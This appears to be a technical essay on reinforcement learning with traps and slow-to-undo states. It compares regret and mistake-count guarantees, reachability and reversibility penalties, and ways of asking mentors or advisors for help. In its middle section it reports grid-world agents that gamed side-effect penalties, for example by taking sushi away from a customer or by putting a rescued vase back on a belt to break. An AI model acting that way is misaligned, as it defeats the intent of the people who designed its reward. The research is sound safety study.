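| 1,000 | 0.001 | 32 million years |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3 trillion years |
| 125,000 | 0.25 | 10^18 years |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 10^21 years |

Reducing τ from 500,000 to 1,000 makes the guarantee apply about 30 trillion times sooner, but it also lowers the benchmark from 0.5 to 0.001. Bartlett and Tewari, by contrast, replaced the diameter with the bias span and kept the optimal gain as the benchmark. A smaller regret bound is therefore an improvement only if the learner still has to match the same policy.

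Guarantees that count mistakes can lower the benchmark in another way. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) counts a step as a mistake when the learner's expected future reward is more than η below the best that any policy could still achieve from its current state. He proves that, with high probability, a variant of the R-Max algorithm makes a limited number of mistakes, however long it runs. The limit is proportional to S²A, apart from logarithms and factors for the horizon and the accuracy. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes such counts as a common way to evaluate learning algorithms.

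Suppose the discounting has an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, η is 0.05, and values are expressed as average reward per step. In G the best value is 0.5, so testing is a mistake. In the million-step pit the best value is about 0.0005, so no plan can fall short of it by 0.05. A learner that tests on its first step and then always stays in G has made one mistake, although it loses half a million units of reward on average. The 160 falls estimated for UCRL2 would count as only 160 mistakes if the learner tested again each time it got out.

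The number of mistakes counted depends on when the learner falls. If a learner stays in G for a while but its rule guarantees that it will test later, up to about 2,300 steps before the fall also count as mistakes, because its expected reward already includes the fall. The steps after the fall don't count, however many there are, and a fall into a true trap would give exactly the same count. γ-regret has a similar weakness.

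*Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) criticizes these counts for a related reason. They cover only the states the learner visits, so a learner that makes few mistakes may still need infinitely many steps to find a policy that is good from every state. A trapped learner is an extreme case, because it makes no more mistakes and learns nothing more about the states it can no longer reach.

Some benchmarks fall to zero if the pit has no exit (ε = 0). For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter define a worst-case optimal value, the long-run average that an agent can still be certain of achieving after any sequence of actions. In the pit this value is 1/2 for every ε > 0 but 0 when ε = 0, so an agent that enters the trap immediately still meets the standard.

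### Why theorists accept a lower benchmark

Kearns and Singh (2002) give the main defence of such standards in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They consider a state with no reward and only one action, which has a small probability at each step of leading to a state with a high reward. Even an agent that knows the environment fully needs a long time to start earning that reward, so a learner can't reasonably be expected to earn it sooner. The policy with the best long-run average may also earn less than others over a limited time.

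Kearns and Singh therefore ask a learner to compete with a policy only after a time that depends on the policy's return mixing time, which is the number of steps after which its average reward stays within η of its long-run average from every starting state. In the million-step pit with η = 0.05, the return mixing time is 10 steps for always testing and 10 million for staying in G. Their learner can run its method for target times of 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn, so the standard rises the longer it runs. The standard in Dong and colleagues' theorem also rises over time.

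This is a good defence for a learner that starts in the pit, since no policy could get it out any faster. It is much weaker for a learner that starts in G, where staying earns 1/2 from the first step. Staying has a long mixing time only because the definition includes starts in P, which this policy would never enter from G. If we considered only starts in G, its mixing time would be a single step. But then no theorem could guarantee that a learner would soon match it, because a learner that has already fallen into P can't. Including every starting state extends the guarantee to learners that have made mistakes, but it also means that a short target time excludes the policy that avoids the mistake.

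For discounted rewards, Kearns and Singh compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state. They argue that a learner can make up for its "youthful mistakes" when every step counts equally, but not when early rewards count most. Kakade's standard has the further advantage of requiring no assumption about mixing. It is reasonable for judging whether a learner makes good use of its current situation, but it can't show whether the learner should have avoided that situation.

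### Mixing times in growing environments

In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021), Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues argue that long mixing times will be normal in large environments. They use the stricter, conventional definition of mixing time, which is the number of steps before a policy's chance of being in each state hardly depends on where it started. They study "scalable" families of MDPs, in which the number or size of the tasks grows but the best policy still spends much of its time in the interior of some region. For these families, they prove that the best policy's mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states.

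Intuitively, an agent's starting point matters for as long as it remains in one region. If an agent works on each task for 10,000 steps before moving on, its position after 1,000 steps depends almost entirely on which task it started with. If each task is ten times as long, this dependence lasts ten times as long. Riemer and colleagues also measured mixing times for successful policies on sequences of Atari games, and found similar growth as they added tasks or lengthened each one.

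They conclude that common learning methods become short-sighted as environments grow. A designer can't wait for a full mixing time before each update, so the learner judges its policy by the few tasks it has just faced. An agent in the pit that judged every policy by the next 1,000 steps would have the same problem, because it would almost never see a recovery.

A mistake doesn't necessarily lose the agent more reward in a larger environment. If every task gives the same reward per step, the average reward doesn't depend on the starting task, however long the agent takes to move between tasks. Kearns and Singh had already pointed out that, for this reason, a policy's return mixing time can be much shorter than its conventional mixing time.

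Riemer and colleagues link mixing times to regret through the diameter, but this part of their argument is weak. They state that a policy's mixing time is at least half the longest expected travel time between two states under that policy. This holds for the number of moves on the shortest route, but not for expected travel time, which they use. The queue with 20 states is a counterexample. With the processor off, its starting length hardly matters after 800 steps, but it takes about 6 × 10^24 steps to fill. The worst-case lower bound on regret that they cite also does not apply to every scalable family.

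Their analysis also assumes that every policy ends up in the same region wherever it starts. They suggest that adding a tiny probability to every transition makes any problem meet this assumption and changes each policy's average reward only slightly. But if P is a true trap, the added transitions lead from G to P and back with equal probability. An agent that tries to stay in G then spends half its time in each state, and its long-run average reward falls from 1/2 to 1/4, however small the added probability is. This is a singular perturbation, like the one in the x–y family.

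Sharper results since 2021, such as those of Zurek and Chen and of Zamir and colleagues, use the bias span instead of mixing times. The span is zero if every task gives the same reward per step. But these methods require the agent to recognize each state, and their bounds grow with the number of states, so they don't cover an agent that uses the Web through a terminal.

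## Avoiding steps that are slow to undo: penalties for return time and requests for help

Most of the learners described so far have to discover for themselves which actions are slow to undo, which in the pit example means falling in at least once. Two kinds of proposal offer more protection without assuming that recovery is quick. One penalizes the agent for the time it would need to get back, and the other lets it ask someone who may know where an action leads.

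### A charge for slow returns

A designer who rewards an agent only for crossing a room quickly may forget about the vase on the shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed to prevent such damage by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent makes other states harder to reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

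R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps from x to y. A return in one step counts as γ, a return in 100 steps as γ^100, and no return as 0. The simplest penalty is β × (1−R), where R is the reachability of some baseline state and the designer chooses β.

In the pit, every action has the same chance ε of getting the agent out, so R = γ × (ε + (1−ε)R), which gives R = γε/(1−γ+γε). With γ = 0.99, R is 0.91 if ε is 0.1, but only 0.0001 if ε is one in a million. R is 0 in a true trap, so the million-step pit scores almost the same as a trap. The table shows 1−R, which is the penalty before multiplying by β:

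| Average time to return | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999999 | γ = 1 | Average reward lost in one fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.09 | 0.00001 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 steps | 0.9999999 | 0.999 | 0 | 500,000,000 |
| never | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

R is one half when the average return takes γ/(1−γ) steps, which is 99 steps for γ = 0.99 and about a million for γ = 0.999999. γ therefore sets the threshold for a near-trap, as it does with discounted reward. With γ = 1, R is the probability of ever getting back. This undiscounted version applies no penalty to a slow return, even one that takes a billion steps, and the full penalty β to a trap.

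1−R equals the share of discounted reward that an agent loses by falling into the pit, but only because the pit gives no reward. If the pit gave 0.49 per step, the agent would lose 2% as much, but the penalty would be the same. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts the time needed to reach a state but not the reward lost on the way.

Suppose a designer sets β to 500,000 so that, with γ = 0.99, the penalty for the million-step pit matches the long-run loss. The penalty would then be 455,000 for a thousand-step pit, where the agent would lose only 500, and 46,000 for a ten-step pit, where it would lose 5. The agent would refuse many risks that are well worth taking despite a possible short delay. With the same β and γ = 0.999999, the penalties for the two quicker pits are 500 and 5, which match the losses. The penalty for the million-step pit is then 250,000, half the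 long-run loss, because discounting reduces the weight of later steps. Much of the excess caution therefore comes from a γ that is too low for the agent's horizon.

An agent that knows about the pit and already loses reward there needs no penalty, and adding one would count the loss twice. The penalty is useful for damage that the reward doesn't include, like the broken vase.

### Compared with what?

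The penalties above were assumed to apply once per fall, but whether they do depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty applies at every step until the agent gets back. It also applies to changes the agent didn't cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Under some penalties with this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

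They also tried comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With γ = 0.99 and this baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The undiscounted version avoided this if it penalized only losses of reachability, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. Penalizing slow but possible returns can therefore lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing.

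Their preferred baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing on just the latest step. With this baseline, each change counts only once, and the agent left both the sushi and the rescued vase alone.

The penalty 1−R also reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next. Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states. In a grid world where the agent had to push a box out of its way, pushing it in any direction made the exact starting arrangement unreachable. The simple penalty was therefore the same for every direction, and the agent pushed the box into a corner. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

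Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, regardless of its value. If each of 100 vases can be intact or broken, breaking the first puts half of all arrangements out of reach, breaking the second a further quarter, and breaking the tenth only about a thousandth. In the two-state pit, the penalty is half of 1−R. If there were a thousand states and only G became slow to reach, the penalty would be at most 0.001, even if G were the only state with any reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

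The experiments show that these penalties can produce the intended behaviour, but not that an agent can learn it safely in a single life. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with a reset after each one. The researchers also tuned β using a performance measure that included the side effects, which a designer who had forgotten about the vase wouldn't have.

### Estimating a return before making one

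To calculate R, the agent needs to know how long a return takes, which Krakovna and colleagues' agent estimates from the moves it has seen. It first assumes that no state can be reached from any other, then updates the shortest known routes after each move. This works if each action always has the same result.

In the million-step pit, the estimate would be wrong both before and after the first recovery. Until the agent gets out, its estimate of R is 0, as it would be in a trap. When an action works, the agent records a one-step route from P to G and raises its estimate to 0.99, although the true value is 0.0001, because it ignores the roughly one million failed attempts. An agent that averaged over the failures would avoid this mistake, but only after it had fallen into the pit.

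In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) instead estimated reversibility from the order of events. They define an action's degree of reversibility within K steps as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the original state in that time. For "test" in the million-step pit, this is about 0.1% for K = 1,000 and 63% for K = 1,000,000. Without a limit on K it is 100%, so "test" counts as reversible, as it does with undiscounted reachability.

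Their method trains a neural network on pairs of observations from the same run, shown in random order, to predict which came first. This training doesn't require anyone to label states as safe or dangerous. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change is probably hard to undo. For example, broken vases come after intact ones, but a pendulum's left and right positions can come in either order.

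For the pit, the result depends on the length of the recorded runs. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, almost none includes a recovery, so G nearly always comes before P and "test" looks irreversible. In a run of a billion steps, the agent can fall in and get out hundreds of times. Moves from P to G are then as common as moves from G to P, so a network that compares nearby observations learns that both orders are equally likely, and the slow pit looks reversible.

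The method can also misclassify a state as a trap if the way out is short but hard to find. Suppose an action leads into the chain from the exact-sequence environment, where the way back takes ten correct actions with four choices each. An agent acting at random would return so rarely that the estimated reversibility could be below one in a million. Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend training on runs by an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

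They used the estimates in two ways. One version subtracts a penalty for hard-to-reverse moves, and the other rejects any action with an estimated reversibility below a threshold and draws again. They reported these results:

- In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an agent with no reward except the penalty reached the maximum score of 200.
- In a version of Cartpole lasting up to 50,000 steps, random actions filtered by the threshold kept the pole up almost indefinitely. Two standard learners reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.
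- In a grid world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with the filter learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly.
- In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, adding the penalty to a standard learner improved its performance, and it solved all 1,000 levels of the test set consistently.

In the grass experiment, the learner avoided damage because the researchers had first trained the filter on runs in which a random agent spoiled grass. This is reasonable where someone can collect such data in a simulator or in a copy of the environment where damage matters little, but a single agent in the pit example would have to fall in to get the data.

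Choosing the threshold also involves a trade-off between safety and learning. One Sokoban position in the paper takes at least 17 moves to undo. A threshold strict enough to rule out every move that is this slow to undo would make many levels harder to solve, but a loose one would let the agent get stuck.

### When is it worth asking?

Suppose an agent in G is about to try an action that leads to the pit with probability p. Someone can tell it where the action leads, but asking costs c. If the agent tests without asking, its expected loss from falling in is p times the pit's loss formula. Asking is therefore better than testing blindly if

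c < p × (1−(1−ε)^T) / (2ε)

With p at 1% and one step per second, the most that the agent should pay is:

| Time left | Ten-step pit | Million-step pit | True trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 0.05 | 50 | 50 |
| 3.2 years | 0.05 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With 2.8 hours left, the agent is right to treat the million-step pit as a trap. If help takes 1,000 units, it shouldn't ask about either the pit or a true trap, because it has too little to lose. With 3.2 years left, it should give up 1,000 units to find out about either one. If help takes 10,000 units, it should ask only about a true trap. An agent that treated the pit as a trap might give up as much as 100 times what the answer is worth.

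The excess is far greater when recovery is quick. Suppose the agent has a thousand untried actions, each with a 1% chance of leading to a ten-step pit, and each request for help carries a penalty of 100. Asking about every action incurs a total penalty of 100,000, while testing them all loses about 50 on average.

The agent's third option is to leave the action untried. Asking is better than that only if c is below (1−p) times what the agent would gain from a successful test. If the action could add at most 10 units over the agent's whole life, asking is worthwhile only if c is below 10, however deep the pit is.

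The agent also needs some idea of ε before it has ever fallen in. If unsure, it can average the loss over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks the pit has a 99% chance of taking ten steps to leave and a 1% chance of being a trap. With 3.2 years left, the average loss from a fall is about 500,000, the same as in the million-step pit, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of a trap. Caution about an unfamiliar action can therefore be reasonable even if most mistakes are easy to undo. But the case for caution depends on the 1% figure, which the agent can't estimate from experience before it has fallen in.

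### Asking for trial runs

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* studies a learner that can request roll-outs, which are trial runs of a policy it specifies. In a large class of multichain MDPs, its "active regret" after T steps is of order √T, and it requests only on the order of log(T) roll-out transitions. At one step per second, log(T) is about 17 after a year and 22 after a century, so running a hundred times longer requires only about 27% more help, ignoring constants. In grid-world tests, the learner did better than R-Max and UCRL, which explore without help.

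A single roll-out would protect an agent from the pit. If the agent asks what happens when it tests and then waits for 1,000 steps, it will almost certainly see one reward of 1/2 followed by zeros. It would need about three million transitions to tell with reasonable confidence whether P is a slow pit or a trap, but the roll-out already shows that staying in G is better for at least 1,000 steps.

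The agent still needs a source for these runs, which could be a good simulator or a second copy of the environment where a fall doesn't matter. Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bound also includes an environment-specific parameter that grows in proportion to the number of states.

### Handing over a decision

A helper may know what to do without being able to predict what would happen otherwise. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent hand over a single decision to an advisor. The advisor's action takes effect as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

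- It never takes an action that reduces the best achievable long-run value.
- It takes an action that is best in the long run with at least some fixed, possibly small, probability.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. From time to time, it draws one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor would never take it under one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent lets the advisor decide.

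Each delegation gives the agent information about which hypothesis is right. Since the list of hypotheses is finite, the agent needs only a limited amount of information, which limits the number of delegations. If H is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most in proportion to H^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore raises these limits by factors of 1,000 and 10. Unlike an agent that always delegates, this one can do better than its advisor, who might choose the best action only occasionally.

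Under Kosoy's definition of a safe action, entering the slow pit counts as safe. The definition compares values in the limit as γ approaches 1, where an agent in P can earn as much as one in G for any ε above zero. An advisor who sometimes walked into a pit with an exit probability of 10^(−30) would meet both conditions, so the agent might take the same action without asking.

The slow exit does appear in the regret bound, through a quantity that measures the loss from a mistake that isn't fatal. Kosoy notes that this quantity is closely related to the bias span, and in the million-step pit it is also 500,000. Suppose "test" leads either to this pit or to a state with a reward of 1 forever, and the advisor picks the best action more than half the time. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound becomes informative for horizons above about 130 million steps, or four years. It guarantees an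 average loss below 0.05 per step only for horizons above about 680,000 years.

A natural fix would be to call an action unsafe if it loses too much value over the agent's actual horizon. This would require a new proof, because the current one relies on safe actions preserving the long-run value exactly. If each safe action could lose a little value, the losses might add up, so the new proof would have to bound their sum.

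### Copying a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of states, so it can eventually learn what to do in each one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, which the agent may never see twice. Their agent can ask a mentor which action to take in the current state, and it copies the answers in similar states. It asks in two cases:

1. It first predicts the mentor's action from past answers. If no earlier state with that answer is close enough to the current one, it asks.
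2. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

The method assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent copies an action the mentor took in a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state are close to those the mentor's own choice would give. The mentor's policy must also come from a known family that isn't too complex. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) proved that such a limit is needed. Its impossibility result uses a very complex family of mentor policies, but only two actions and random states on a line segment.

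If n numbers describe each state, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average regret to 0.05 per step takes 160,000 steps for n = 1, 64 million for n = 2, and 4 × 10^28 for n = 10. At one step per second, the first two take 44 hours and two years. Under the same formula, for n = 10, the agent could ask questions on about half of its first million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that growth is "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that starting with recorded data could help a lot.

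These bounds don't include the diameter or the bias span, and the method works even in environments with true traps because it treats every mistake as potentially permanent. The proof limits the total probability of ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone, then multiplies it by about T, since one wrong step could ruin everything that follows. In a ten-step pit, a wrong step loses only about 5 units, but over a year at one step per second, the proof allows for a loss of up to 32 million.

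The algorithm asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, regardless of whether a mistake there would take ten steps to undo or could never be undone. In an environment where most mistakes are quick to undo, an agent that first checked how long recovery would take could ask for help far less often. But to do this safely, it would need to estimate return times in unfamiliar states, where it has the least data.

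### What the helper has to know

Kosoy argues that relying on a helper isn't a strong assumption, because if a person can do a task, someone already has the knowledge needed to do it safely. This is convincing for driving or surgery, but less so for an action that nobody has tried, or one whose consequences take longer to appear than anyone has watched. A mentor who has always stayed in G may know nothing about "test" except that people don't do it.

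Such a mentor keeps the agent out of the pit, but also out of any better state that "test" might lead to. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so an agent that copies an overcautious mentor has no regret, even if it loses 1/2 per step forever compared with the best policy. In Kosoy's setting, the guarantee would no longer apply, because the same mentor never takes the best action and so would violate the second condition.

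The helper must also be available when the agent needs to decide. Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings where people already work alongside the machine, such as an autonomous car with a backup driver, and note that a mentor may not always be available. If the agent has to wait for an answer, the waiting time is part of c. Waiting is harmless in G because staying gives the same reward as testing, but in a car that is about to crash, a late answer is useless.

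### Asking for a rescue

It may take less human effort if an agent asks for help after it gets stuck than before every risky action. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that can request a reset, for example when an arm has pushed an object off the table. After each reset, a person labels some recent states as reversible or irreversible. These labels are used to train a classifier, and the robot requests a reset when the classifier predicts that it is stuck. The robot also loses reward for entering irreversible states, so it learns to avoid them.

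In this setting, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible until the reset. The person can therefore find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A run of a million steps needs about 20 labels. When the robot had to handle objects, the method needed around 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It also needed far fewer resets than a version of Grinsztajn and colleagues' method that could request resets.

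Xie and colleagues define a state as irreversible only if the agent can never get back by itself, so a correctly trained robot in the million-step pit would never ask for a rescue. A person might sensibly label the pit irreversible anyway, but the search for the moment of the fall could then fail. If the robot had fallen in and got out before the middle of the run, the middle state would look reversible, and the method would label the whole first half reversible.

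In one experiment, set in a maze with trenches that the robot couldn't leave, the classifier marked almost everything away from the route to the goal as stuck, including places the robot could easily return from. This excessive caution did no harm because the robot didn't need to go to those places, but it could have kept the robot from learning a new route if the task had changed.

A reliable rescue also makes it less valuable to ask for advice beforehand. If an agent loses J units of reward by being rescued, falling in never has to lose it much more than J, so with a 1% risk of falling in, it should give up at most about J/100 for advice. For the million-step pit with 3.2 years left, a rescue that loses the agent 1,000 units lowers this limit from 5,000 to about 10.

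The agent doesn't need to know ε to decide well when to call for help. It can wait until it has lost J units of reward in the pit, which takes 2J steps, and then call. If it gets out sooner, it avoids the further J units that a rescue would take away. If it doesn't, it loses 2J in total, which is at most twice what it would have lost if it had known in advance how long its own escape would take. With J at 1,000 and one step per second, it should wait about 33 minutes. The same guarantee holds for a ten-step pit, a million-step pit and a trap, as long as someone outside can reach the agent and put it back in G.
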